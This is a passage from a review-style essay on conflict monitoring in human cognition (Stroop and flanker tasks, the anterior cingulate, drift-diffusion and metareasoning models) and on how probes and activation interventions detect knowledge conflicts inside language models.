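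Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick replied that the theory predicts a link with response time. Conflict varies within each type of trial, because chance fluctuations can keep both responses active for longer even when the word and colour match. A slow matched trial may therefore contain as much conflict as a fast mismatched one, so comparing trials of equal duration removes some of the difference the researchers are looking for. The reply is reasonable, but if conflict and time rise together, researchers can't use scans that show activity rising with both to decide between the two explanations. The flickering pattern is harder to explain as conflict, but it shows only that time can raise activity in the region, not that time accounts for all of it.

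### Is it control or learning?

A second dispute is whether conflict adaptation exists. The flanker task with two letters has only two incompatible strings, SSHSS and HHSHH, so an incompatible trial repeats the previous string half the time when it follows another incompatible trial, and never when it follows a compatible one. People respond faster to repeated stimuli, so they could be faster on incompatible trials that follow other incompatible trials without any change in control. Mayr and colleagues reported flanker results that fit this explanation, which is why Kerns and colleagues removed repetitions from their Stroop data.

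Removing repetitions does not rule out other kinds of learning. Suppose the word RED appears in red ink on 75 percent of its trials. A person can learn, without noticing, that the word RED usually goes with the answer "red". This speeds up the matched trials and slows down the others, which widens the gap between them. When mismatches are frequent, the word no longer predicts the matching answer, and the gap shrinks. Learning which answers go with which words can therefore produce results that look like a change in attention. People may also learn the pace of a task and prepare to respond at the usual moment, which helps most on trials that take the usual time.

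Defenders of the theory have responded with experiments in which the test words are equally informative in every block. People still show less interference when the rest of the list contains many mismatches, which supports the view that they can prepare for conflict. But learning probably explains much of the effect in older experiments. This somewhat weakens the study by Carter and colleagues, which varied the frequency of mismatches and took faster responses as a sign of stronger control.

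### Is the anterior cingulate necessary?

Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but not which ones the task depends on. Botvinick and colleagues predicted that damage to the anterior cingulate would reduce conflict adaptation, slowing after errors, and the effect of frequent mismatches. In 2005, Fellows and Farah tested four patients with such damage. The patients showed a normal Stroop effect, adjusted normally when the frequency of conflict changed, and slowed after errors as other people do.

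A much larger study, *Cognitive Control & the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It examined the Stroop scores of 176 patients with injuries in different parts of the brain. Poor scores were associated with damage to the left lateral frontal cortex, and damage to the anterior cingulate did not help to predict them. On a measure where lower is better, a statistical model based on the lateral regions scored 6.37, one based on the anterior cingulate 12.16, and one based on both 13.27. The sample could reveal effects in this area, because the ability to list words beginning with a given letter did depend on medial frontal regions, including the anterior cingulate.

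One reply is that overall Stroop scores are the wrong measure, because a person who lost the monitor could still name colours fairly well but fail to adjust from one trial to the next. Cipolotti and colleagues answer that losing either detection or control should lower the overall score. The equation does not clearly imply this. If C stayed fixed at a moderately high value, the network would still handle many mismatches well, and the loss of the monitor would show up mainly as a failure to adjust. However, the objection to overall scores does not apply to Fellows and Farah, who measured adjustment.

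Other patients do show the predicted loss. Di Pellegrino and colleagues reported in 2007 that people with damage further forward in the cingulate had no conflict adaptation in a related task. In 2012, Sheth and colleagues studied patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who were treated by surgically destroying a small part of the anterior cingulate. Before the operation, the patients adjusted to the difficulty of the previous trial, and neurons in the region responded to the difficulty of both that trial and the current one. Immediately afterwards, the patients were still slower on harder trials but no longer adjusted, as the theory predicts if the operation removes the monitor and leaves the competition intact. However, there were few patients, and a brain just after surgery may not be typical. In macaques, damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex has impaired the adjustment, but damage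 to the anterior cingulate has not.

These results are evidence against a single indispensable region, but people might still monitor conflict somewhere else or in several places at once. Cipolotti and colleagues reject the idea of a detector altogether, partly because whether two responses conflict depends on the whole system, including the controller that would receive the detector's signal. The simulations work around this problem by computing conflict only from the activity of the response units and the inhibitory connections between them.

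### Is the signal about conflict or expected error?

Activity in the anterior cingulate could also reflect a learned expectation of failure. Carter, Braver and colleagues (1998), in *Anterior Cingulate Cortex, Error Detection, and the Online Monitoring of Performance*, found that the region was active during errors and also during correct responses when competition between responses was high. They concluded that it detects conditions in which errors are likely. They were referring to conflict, but a person could also learn from experience which situations often lead to errors. Brown and Braver tested this idea in 2005 with cues that differed in how often errors followed them. The cue followed by more errors produced more activity, even on trials without response conflict. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues later reported experiments that did not support this finding.

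Recordings from single neurons suggest that this may be a false choice. In 2022, Fu and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of patients doing the Stroop task and another conflict task. Some neurons responded to conflict, some to errors, and some to the probability of conflict, and all three kinds were mixed together in the same area. Some of the activity generalised across the two tasks, and some was specific to each. Some neurons also signalled conflict after the response, when the signal could only help update expectations about later trials. A brain scan averages over many thousands of neurons, so it would blend these signals into one.

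*The Expected Value of Control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) offers a broader account, in which the anterior cingulate cortex estimates whether more control is worth the effort. In this account, conflict is one piece of evidence that more control would help.

### Conflict between intuitions

The Stroop and flanker tasks take about a second, but psychologists who study reasoning face a similar question about decisions that take much longer. Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive answers from slower deliberation, so they must explain what starts the deliberation. It can't start because people deliberated and found that their intuition was wrong, since they would already be deliberating.

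The psychologist Wim De Neys proposes that people often have two intuitions and detect the conflict between them. In a typical experiment, participants guess the job of a person picked at random from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. They read a description of the person that fits the stereotype of a doctor. Most answer "doctor", although the description would have to fit doctors 199 times as often as nurses to make the two jobs equally likely. People who give this answer tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do in a version with 995 doctors and 5 nurses, where the numbers and the stereotype agree. De Neys concludes that they are sensitive to the numbers even when they fail to use them.

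Gordon Pennycook and colleagues turned the idea into a three-stage model in 2015. A problem first brings up one or more intuitive answers. If the person then detects a conflict between them, they begin to deliberate. They may set the first answer aside and work out another, or look for reasons to keep it, which Pennycook and colleagues call rationalisation. A person who detects a conflict can therefore think for longer and still give the same wrong answer.

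In De Neys's later version (2023), a person starts deliberating when two intuitions are so close in strength that uncertainty passes a threshold, and stops when uncertainty falls below it again. Unlike the equation for the flanker task, this rule determines how long the person works on the current problem. But if it used only the difference in strength, it could not distinguish conflict from ignorance, just as entropy cannot.

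Experiments that ask for two answers support the claim that people can detect conflict early. People first answer under time pressure while holding something else in memory, which leaves little room for deliberation, and then answer again with as much time as they want. They are already less confident in their first answer when the problem involves conflict. Many people whose final answer is correct also gave that answer first, so correct answers do not always come from deliberation.

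This evidence has limits. In 2012, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler varied the numbers in problems like the one about nurses and doctors. People who gave the stereotyped answer took longer only when the numbers were extreme, so detection may be much weaker in less contrived cases. Averages can also hide people who detect nothing. Most of these experiments compare problems with conflict to problems with agreement, so agreement could be raising confidence rather than conflict lowering it. Neutral problems, in which the numbers favour neither answer, help separate these explanations, as plain colour squares do in the Stroop task. Slower answers and lower confidence show that people are sensitive to the conflict, but they don't show that detecting it causes people to deliberate.

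### What a model would have to satisfy

Researchers can test a neural network against the theory part by part.

| Part of the theory | In the simulated network | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Two response units that inhibit each other are active together | Two answers that exclude each other in the task at hand are active together |
| Monitoring | One unit's activity equals the energy | Some quantity rises with the competition, and later computation depends on it |
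| Updating | Control moves up or down in proportion to the energy | More conflict produces a larger change, which fades when conflict is low |
| Bias | Attention shifts to the middle letter, or responses start further from the threshold | The relevant evidence gains influence, or the model commits to an answer later |

The disputes about human experiments also apply to tests of AI models. Researchers would have to compare inputs of the same length and difficulty, because a signal that tracks the amount of processing could be mistaken for a conflict signal. They would also have to make sure that the model is not reacting to words or formats that appeared alongside contradictions in its training data.

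Cause and effect should be easier to test in language models than in people. Botvinick and colleagues predicted that stimulating the neurons that respond to conflict would make behaviour more focused or more cautious, even with no additional conflict in the task. Researchers can do the equivalent in a model by adding a probe's direction to its activations.

A model would not need to share every feature of the human case. It could detect conflict without having a monitor in one place or being able to report the conflict in words. It could also adjust within a single answer, where each new token could serve as a trial and conflict at one token could change how the model processes later ones. Because a language model's weights are fixed, it could carry an adjustment from one question to the next only through the text or stored activations of the same conversation.

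The theory does not require extra computation either. In the flanker simulation, the network responds to conflict by attending to a different part of the input, and it finishes the next incompatible trial sooner. A language model would satisfy every row of the table if it gave more weight to the relevant passage after a contradiction and then answered at its usual length.

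## When more thinking time improves a decision

People who answer too quickly make mistakes that a little more time would have prevented. But thinking longer takes time they could use for something else, and some questions stay just as hard however long they think. Psychologists study this trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two answers as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence.

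### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Most of the dots move at random, and the person has to decide whether the rest are moving left or right. In the model, a running total x starts at zero and changes over each short interval dt by

dx = A dt + c dW

The drift A is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up. The term dW is a random fluctuation, and c sets its size. The person gives the correct answer if x reaches a threshold z before −z, and the wrong answer if it reaches −z first. With a higher threshold, the person needs more evidence before answering.

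*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces the model to a statistical test that Barnard and Wald developed independently in the 1940s. The test compares two hypotheses by keeping a running total. Each observation adds the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than the other, and the test stops when the total reaches a limit. For a given error rate, no other method needs fewer observations on average.

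Two formulas give the model's error rate and its mean decision time:

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The table shows the effect of doubling the threshold from 1 to 2, with c = 1.

| Drift | Errors at z = 1 | Errors at z = 2 | Time at z = 1 | Time at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.76 | 1.93 |
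| 0.2 | 40.1% | 31.0% | 0.99 | 3.80 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 4.00 |

With a drift of 1, the higher threshold adds 1.2 units of time and prevents 85 percent of the errors. With a drift of 0.2, it adds 2.8 units and prevents less than a quarter of them. With no drift, x moves at random until it reaches one of the thresholds, so the extra three units of time prevent no errors. These decisions are also the slowest in the table, so a long decision time does not show that the extra time improved accuracy.

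Like entropy, the model does not distinguish conflict from ignorance, because its drift is zero both when the two answers have strong, equal support and when neither has any. But it shows that the benefit of more time depends on whether further evidence would favour one answer.

### How high the threshold should be

One way to choose a threshold is to add up the cost of time and the cost of errors. Let q be the cost of an error, measured in units of decision time. The total cost of a decision is then

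cost = mean decision time + q × error rate

In the table, doubling the threshold is worthwhile at a drift of 1 if the penalty for an error is more than about 11.5 units of time. At a drift of 0.2, the penalty has to be more than about 31 units, and at zero drift doubling the threshold is never worthwhile. Bogacz and colleagues cite an experiment by Busemeyer and Rapoport in which people chose thresholds close to those that minimise this kind of combined penalty for time and errors.

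The best threshold is low when the evidence is either very weak or very strong. A person with no evidence should guess immediately, and a person with overwhelming evidence can answer almost as quickly. If an error is penalized as much as 10 units of time, the best threshold is 0 when the drift (the strength of the evidence) is 0, 0.50 at a drift of 0.2, 1.34 at a drift of 1 and 0.62 at a drift of 5.

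If the penalty for an error rises to 1,000 units, the best threshold is 3.8 at a drift of 1 and 10.7 at a drift of 0.2. The average decision then takes 3.8 units of time at the higher drift and about 52 at the lower one. A long decision can therefore be worthwhile when the evidence is weak and the penalty for a mistake is very large, as long as there is some evidence to find.

So far the drift has always favoured the correct answer or neither answer. But some questions are misleading, and more thought about them strengthens the case for the wrong answer. Bogacz and colleagues represent this by letting the drift vary between questions. If the drift has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, it is negative for 16 percent of questions. A higher threshold makes the wrong answer more likely on those questions, and the overall error rate cannot fall below 16 percent at any threshold.

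Extra time also helps less if early evidence influences how a person treats later evidence. In another version of the model, the total x speeds up in whichever direction it already leans. Raising the threshold then cannot reduce errors below a certain level, because random fluctuations at the start push some decisions too far the wrong way to recover. This resembles rationalisation, in which a person looks for reasons to keep their first answer.

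### How conflict can raise the threshold

In Botvinick and colleagues' feedback loop, conflict on one trial changes control on the next. *Hold your horses* (Frank, 2006) proposed a faster mechanism, in which conflict delays the current decision. This mechanism involves the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. The nucleus is part of the basal ganglia, which help select actions by releasing some and holding back others.

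Frank simulated this circuit as a network with four possible responses. Each response has its own "Go" signal to release it and "NoGo" signal to hold it back. The simulated subthalamic nucleus adds a "Global NoGo" signal that holds back all four. This signal is stronger when several responses are active at once. Feedback from another part of the circuit soon switches it off, and a Go signal can then release a response.

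The network learned by trial and error which response to give to each of four cues. The best response earned a reward 80 percent of the time for two of the cues and 70 percent of the time for the other two. Frank then presented an 80 percent cue and a 70 percent cue together, which activated two learned responses. The full network took longer than with single cues and tended to choose the better response. Without the subthalamic nucleus, the network did not slow down and chose the 70 percent response as often as the 80 percent one. It still responded correctly to single cues, so it had learned the values but answered before it could compare them.

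In this simulation, conflict delays the response, and the delay improves the choice only because the network has already learned which response is better. If both responses had earned rewards equally often, the same conflict would have produced the same delay without improving the choice.

*Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation Reverses Mediofrontal Influence over Decision Threshold* (Cavanagh et al., 2011) tested the idea in people. Participants learned how often different symbols led to a reward, then chose between pairs of them. Conflict was high when the two symbols had similar values. The researchers recorded electrical activity over the medial frontal cortex and used the drift-diffusion model to estimate each person's threshold. When conflict was high, stronger activity at 4 to 8 cycles per second was associated with a higher threshold. In patients with Parkinson's disease, electrical stimulation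 of the subthalamic nucleus reversed this relationship, and the patients chose more impulsively.

*Neural Correlates of Decision Thresholds in the Human Subthalamic Nucleus* (Herz, Zavala and colleagues, 2016) found that activity in the nucleus predicted changes in the decision threshold from trial to trial, although the relationship depended on how cautious the person was being. In *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation* (2018), researchers stimulated the nucleus at different moments while patients made a visual decision. Patients normally slowed down on difficult trials, and stimulation reduced this slowing only if it came within a particular window during the decision. This is good evidence that the nucleus helps delay difficult decisions, but weaker evidence about conflict, since a decision can be difficult just because the visual information is poor.

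### Why conflict differs from weak evidence

Mismatched Stroop words are harder than matched ones, and people's errors on them tend to be fast. The standard model can't reproduce this pattern just by giving mismatched words a lower drift, because a low drift makes fast and slow answers almost equally unreliable. *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* attributes this failure to the model's assumption that the drift stays the same throughout a trial.

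Ulrich, Schröter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic and controlled stimulus processing in conflict tasks*, replaced the constant drift with the sum of two processes. A controlled process handles the relevant feature, such as the ink colour, and builds up steadily. An automatic process handles the irrelevant feature, such as the word, and produces a pulse that rises quickly and then fades. Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, review a decade of work with this model. With A and c as before, and P for the height of the pulse, its equation is

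x(t) = At ± P e^(−t/τ) [te / ((a−1)τ)]^(a−1) + cW(t)

The pulse is positive when the two features agree and negative when they conflict. The constants a and τ set its shape, and it peaks at time (a−1)τ. W(t) is the sum of the random fluctuations up to time t.

Suppose A and c are both 1, and a pulse of height 0.5 peaks at time 0.2 (a = 2 and τ = 0.2). The table shows how often a person would be right if they had to answer at a given moment, based on whether x was above or below zero. The last column shows the same accuracy for weak evidence, with a drift of 0.2 and no pulse.

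| Time of the answer | Correct, with conflict | Correct, with weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 57% |
| 1.6 | 90% | 60% |

This kind of conflict makes fast answers worse and extra time much more valuable. The person in conflict is right less often than chance at first, but by the end is right far more often than the person with weak evidence.

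People show the same early dip. In *Conditional accuracy in response interference tasks*, Stins, Polderman and colleagues (2008) sorted answers in the flanker task by speed. When the outer letters called for the wrong button, answers given in under 400 milliseconds were right less than half the time. Guessing between the two buttons would have been right about half the time, so the outer letters must have pulled these fast answers towards the wrong button. The outer letters no longer affected accuracy in answers slower than 600 milliseconds.

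Participants in that experiment chose their own speed, so their fast trials may have differed from their slow ones in other ways. The forced-response method avoids this problem by letting the experimenter control how much time people have to prepare an answer. The experimenter fixes the moment at which people must respond and varies how long before it the stimulus appears (Lee, Sellers and colleagues, 2025, *The forced-response method*).

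Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, limited people's preparation time to reveal their habits. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli, then learned a new version with two of the keys swapped. One group had practised the original version for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. When time was short, the first group pressed the old, now incorrect keys more often than the second group. These slips were most common 300 to 600 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. The groups did not differ when they had more than 600 milliseconds, according to the summary of the experiment in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*.

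However, more time does not weaken every habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared a task with swapped responses to one in which an outcome people had been working for lost its value. With more preparation time, habitual responses became less common in the first task but more common in the second. Researchers therefore have to check whether the recovery seen in conflict tasks also occurs in any new task.

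The recovery also does not require conflict detection. In Ulrich and colleagues' model, the pulse fades on every trial, matched or mismatched, and the threshold stays the same. Janczyk and colleagues mention that the automatic activation may fade because it decays on its own or because the brain actively suppresses it. *A revised diffusion model for conflict tasks* (2023) fits the same kind of data without suppression. The irrelevant feature loses influence over time, but the evidence it has already contributed stays in the total. A person or a neural network could therefore do better on conflict trials by answering later on every trial. A conflict signal would save time by limiting the delay to the trials that need it.

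### Deciding whether to think further

The drift-diffusion model applies to repeated choices between two answers. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a more general rule in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), which treats a computation as an action with a cost. The value of a computation is

expected value of the best choice after computing − expected value of the current choice − cost of computing

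Suppose a traveller values taking the train at 10 and the coach at 9. Studying the coach timetable would change the coach's estimated value to either 13 or 5, with equal probability. The traveller would take the coach in the first case and the train in the second, for an average value of 11.5. That is 1.5 more than taking the train without studying the timetable, so studying it is worthwhile if the traveller would give up less than 1.5 in value to avoid the effort. If studying could change the coach's value only to 9.5 or 8.5, the traveller would take the train either way, and the effort would be wasted.

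This rule explains why conflict is often, but not always, a good reason to think longer. If the coach's value starts at 10, equal to the train's, and can still move by 4 either way, studying the timetable gains 2 instead of 1.5. If it starts at 6, it can at most equal the train's, so the gain is zero. Close competition therefore makes further computation more valuable, as long as the estimates could still change. If the traveller already knows that both options are worth exactly 10, further computation cannot improve the choice, even though the options are tied.

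The rule is hard to apply in practice because working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald addressed this by estimating the benefit of one step at a time. This takes little computation, but it undervalues steps that are useful only in combination, such as the first half of a proof.

The expected value of control, which Shenhav and colleagues proposed as an account of the anterior cingulate cortex, applies similar reasoning to mental effort:

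EVC(signal, state) = Σ_i Pr(outcome_i | signal, state) × Value(outcome_i) − Cost(signal)

A control signal specifies what to do, such as attending to the ink colour, and how strongly to do it. The state includes the task and the person's condition. The value of an outcome includes its immediate reward and the discounted value of what the person can do afterwards. Shenhav and colleagues assume that the cost rises with the strength of the signal, and they support this with experiments in which people gave up rewards to avoid mentally demanding tasks.

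For example, suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one earns none, with points deducted for effort. Weak control gives a 60 percent chance of being right with no deduction, moderate control gives 85 percent with 1 point deducted, and strong control gives 90 percent with 3 points deducted. The expected values are 6, 7.5 and 6, so moderate control is best. On a harder problem, the same three levels might give 50, 55 and 57 percent. The expected values are then 5, 4.5 and 2.7, so weak control is best, even though the problem may involve more conflict.

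Conflict, like errors, delays and pain, can signal a need for more control. How much control to apply also depends on the stakes, the effort it takes and how much it would help. As in the flanker simulation, the best response to conflict may be closer attention to the relevant feature rather than more time, because closer attention increases the drift (the average rate at which evidence accumulates).

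A person or machine rarely knows in advance how much further thought will help, but can estimate it from experience with similar problems and from progress on the current one. If the evidence is still evenly balanced after a long time, the drift is probably low and more thought is less likely to help. A threshold that falls over time accounts for this by letting the decision end with less evidence. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease* (Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that people's thresholds fall during some decisions, which helps them overcome indecision. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus did not change this fall in a task without conflict, time pressure or reward, so the mechanism that delays a decision may differ from the one that eventually ends it.

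Conflict justifies further thought only if thought is likely to settle it. In the Stroop task it usually is, because the ink colour is visible and the word's influence soon fades. If a patient ticks "no allergies" on a form and writes "penicillin" underneath, rereading the form may confirm what the patient wrote, but it cannot show which statement is true, whereas asking the patient could.

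## Signs of conflict in a model's activations and answers

A model can spend more computation on a conflict only if the competing answers are active inside it. Wrong answers are the easiest evidence of this to collect. In the text version of the Stroop task in *CogBattery*, a written colour label replaces the ink, and the model has to name the label and ignore the colour word. When the label and the word differed, accuracy fell by an average of 37 percentage points for the 54 models and 5 for people, a loss psychologists call the congruency effect.

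On mismatched trials, the models answered with the word instead of the ink color 37.6 percent of the time, which accounts for about 84 percent of their errors. People did so 4.2 percent of the time, which accounts for a little over half of theirs. The gap between models and people was 33 percentage points overall but 9 points for the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, and only four of those nine gave the word more often than people did. The comparison is rough because the people saw real ink and had to answer quickly.

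*CogBattery* covers only models with public weights. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three closed models from 2025 on a sorting task based on the implicit association test, in which some category pairings fit a stereotype and others go against it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower when the pairings went against stereotypes about gender and careers than when they fit them. The drop was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to zero for GPT-5.

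### Competition behind correct answers

A model that makes no errors may still have two answers competing inside it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this with redefined words. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weak associations, such as "class". The score is the advantage of the correct answer over the familiar one:

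S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

In one small model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, S averaged 16.6 with the control words and was 8.0 with "doctor". "Forest" was about 17 million times as likely as "hospital" with a control word and still about 3,000 times as likely with "doctor", so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

Wang ran 176 such items on 11 model settings with one to nine billion parameters. The familiar meaning reduced the average advantage in all 11, by between 1.3 and 2.7. The reduction was larger when the model more strongly preferred the familiar answer without any redefinition, as one would expect if that answer were competing. This relationship held for three of the four kinds of redefinition, but not for antonyms, such as "small" redefined as "big", which also produced the smallest reductions.

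Teker and colleagues tested whether models barely represent the ink colour in pictures, using CLIP, a model that scores how well captions fit an image. On mismatched Stroop images, CLIP chose the caption with the right ink colour about 20 percent of the time. When the researchers scrambled the letters into a nonsense word, it did so about 78 percent of the time. CLIP can therefore represent the ink colour of printed letters, but a readable colour word either overrides or suppresses it, and the experiment does not show which. Both colours would be active at once only if the word overrides the ink colour.

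### Training a probe for conflict

To look for conflict before the last layer, researchers train linear probes on the activations of intermediate layers. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, did this for contradictions between a passage and a model's memory:

1. They asked Llama3-8B factual questions without any passage and recorded its answers.
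2. They paired each question with a passage that supported the remembered answer and with another that supported a different answer.
3. They ran the model on both versions and saved the activations at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer.
4. For each layer, they trained a probe to tell the two versions apart and tested it on new examples.

The probes performed at chance in the earliest layers. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 8 of 32, peaked at about 90 percent at layer 14 and then declined slightly. A second set of probes, which predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, did best at layer 16. The researchers suggest that the model chooses a source after it registers the conflict. The two-layer gap between the peaks is consistent with that order, but it does not show that the first signal influences the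 choice.

These models are now old, but later work has found detectable signals for other kinds of conflict. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied contradictions between pieces of evidence in the same prompt. They trained probes to distinguish conflicting from consistent inputs for six kinds of conflict. In the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC exceeded 0.85 for most of the six. Conflicts over dates became detectable in earlier layers, probably because the prompts contained explicit timestamps, while misinformation and conflicts that take several steps of inference to notice became detectable in later layers.

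Conflicts within a model's memory may appear in even later layers. Pham and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on contradictory biographies and found a rise in uncertainty in its last layers. The same rise appeared in three other models. If the conflict begins that late, any extended computation in response has to happen while the model writes later tokens.

A model may not resolve a conflict even when the conflict can be read from its activations. On questions with a single correct answer, the Llama model in Yang and colleagues' experiment was right only 20 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the kind of conflict, and GPT-5 was right 44 to 68 percent of the time. The models also relied too heavily on whichever piece of evidence came first.

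### Following conflict through a reasoning trace

Tang and colleagues probed their three vision-language models throughout the reasoning traces, rather than once per question at the end of the prompt. They trained the probes to classify each token as free of conflict or as showing a conflict between picture and text, picture and memory, or text and memory. The signal was clearest in the middle to late layers, around layer 20 in the two 7-billion-parameter models and layer 39 in the 11-billion-parameter model.

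In the headline result, linear probes reached an AUROC of 93.2 to 98.8 percent. But when the researchers tested only whether the probe could detect a conflict at single tokens, it missed 46.6 percent of the tokens in conflicting passages. It missed 67.1 percent when the conflict was between the picture and the model's memory.

The two results differ because the higher one comes from scoring whole passages. Each passage gets the highest score of any token in it, so one clear token is enough, and words like "the" do not count against the probe. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a passage contains a signal, but another language model had already marked where each passage began and ended. A monitor that runs while the model is writing would not have those boundaries.

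False alarms would also be a problem. The probe flagged 11.3 percent of the tokens outside conflicting passages. Suppose 50 tokens in a trace of 1,000 belong to conflicting passages, which is close to the average in these data. The probe would flag about 27 of them and about 107 of the other 950, so only one flag in five would be correct. Software that made the model think longer after every flag would usually do so where there was no conflict.

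### What a probe can mistake for conflict

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property researchers meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell three kinds of reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B. At layer 32 of 40, the probes were right every time. After the researchers removed differences linked to the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, which is chance for three categories.

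The experiment shows that a perfect score can be weak evidence that a model represents categories differently when those categories come from different sources. The fall in score doesn't prove that the model represents all three kinds of reasoning alike. Each kind came from a single dataset, so removing the differences between datasets also removed any differences between kinds of reasoning.

This objection applies to part of Tang and colleagues' results. In two of their models, the probes identified every sample in which the text contradicted the model's memory. But all of those samples came from one set of questions and used one template, with several false answers and a question about whether they were the reason. Samples of the other two kinds of conflict came from different image collections and had different instructions, so the probes could have detected the template rather than the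 conflict. The objection is weaker when the probes distinguish conflicting passages from other passages, since both occur in the same traces.

To label those passages, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5 split each trace into small factual claims, check them against the picture, the text or known facts, and mark each one as supported or as a kind of conflict. Human annotators checked a tenth of the labels and mostly agreed with one another. But a claim can contradict the picture without the correct claim being active as a rival, so the probe may respond to the model writing something false even when there is no effective conflict.

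Probes meant to detect conflict between a passage and a model's memory can also pick up surface cues. Yang and colleagues note that many earlier datasets create contradictions by changing only a name in a passage. The new name may fit poorly with the surrounding text, and a probe could respond to that mismatch even if the model never recalled its own answer. One check would be to run the probe on altered passages about facts the model has never learned. If it gave them equally high scores, it would not be measuring a conflict with memory.

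Another check is to compare the probe with classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes on Llama 3.1 8B that identify the capabilities a request calls for, rather than conflict. On ordinary requests, the probes were right 94 percent of the time and the best text classifier 86 percent. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60 percent and the best text classifier to 39 percent. The probes had relied partly on wording, but the activations also contained information that the text classifiers missed. A conflict probe that beat text classifiers on misleadingly worded examples would be more convincing than one with a high score on ordinary examples.

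### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers change the activations and look for a change in the answer. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of a model into another. Wang used this method on redefined antonyms in five models with one to two billion parameters, copying activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt. If M is the correct answer's advantage in logits, the recovery is

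R = (M_patched − M_conflict) / (M_control − M_conflict)

A value of 1 means that the patch restored the whole advantage. Wang patched three positions: the redefined word, its new meaning, and the redefined word again in the question. The average recovery was between 0.92 and 1.06 in every model. Recovery near 1 is not very surprising here, because the prompts differ only in the redefined word, so patching that word in an early layer is almost the same as replacing it.

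The separate logits are more informative. In four of the five models, the patch changed the correct answer's logit by less than 2 and lowered the familiar answer's by 3 to 6. This suggests that the familiar answer had been more active in the conflict prompt while the correct one stayed about as active, as effective conflict requires. The evidence is only suggestive, because all the logits can shift by the same amount without changing any probability.

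After a model answered with one of two contradictory facts, Pham and colleagues amplified the 30 attention heads (the parts of an attention component that work in parallel) that contributed most to the other fact. This flipped the answer in 84 to 99 percent of cases for the invented biographies, depending on the model, and in 48 to 78 percent for real-world facts. The fact missing from the original answer was therefore still available to the model.

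Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that handle conflict in general. They selected heads that contributed strongly to one of the competing answers in at least half of the conflicts, then replaced their activations with those from a model trained without the contradictions. This flipped 5 to 52 percent of the answers about invented people and 3 to 29 percent of those about real facts. They think it more likely that separate circuits retrieve each fact and that the stronger signal determines the answer. Their search was coarse and could have missed a shared circuit. But if they are right, a model can contain and resolve a conflict without any part of the network monitoring it.

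Other interventions also change which evidence wins:

- Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out features that differed between runs in which the model followed a passage and runs in which it followed its memory. Editing these features made the model favour either source.
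- *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) removed directions learned from prompts in which retrieved text clashed with a procedure the model was supposed to follow. This partly restored the correct answer's advantage. Directions learned from the whole prompt worked better than those from the retrieved text alone, so the harmful influence included the context as well as the misleading detail.
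- Yang and colleagues shifted activations towards the average of those produced by each piece of evidence on its own. On conflicts over dates, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 19.5 to 38.7 percent. The shift corrected the preference for early evidence and did not act on the conflict signal that their probes had found.

Tang and colleagues used their conflict probe to change what a model wrote. Software used the probe to score the most likely next tokens and favoured those that seemed less likely to lead to conflict. In one model, this lowered the rate of conflict between picture and text from 10 to 2 percent. Because the added software responded to the signal, the result does not show that the model would do so by itself.

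These experiments show that competing evidence affects the answer. To test whether the model also monitors conflict, researchers would have to change the conflict signal without changing the support for each answer, then check whether the model processed the evidence differently.

### A pattern like conflict adaptation

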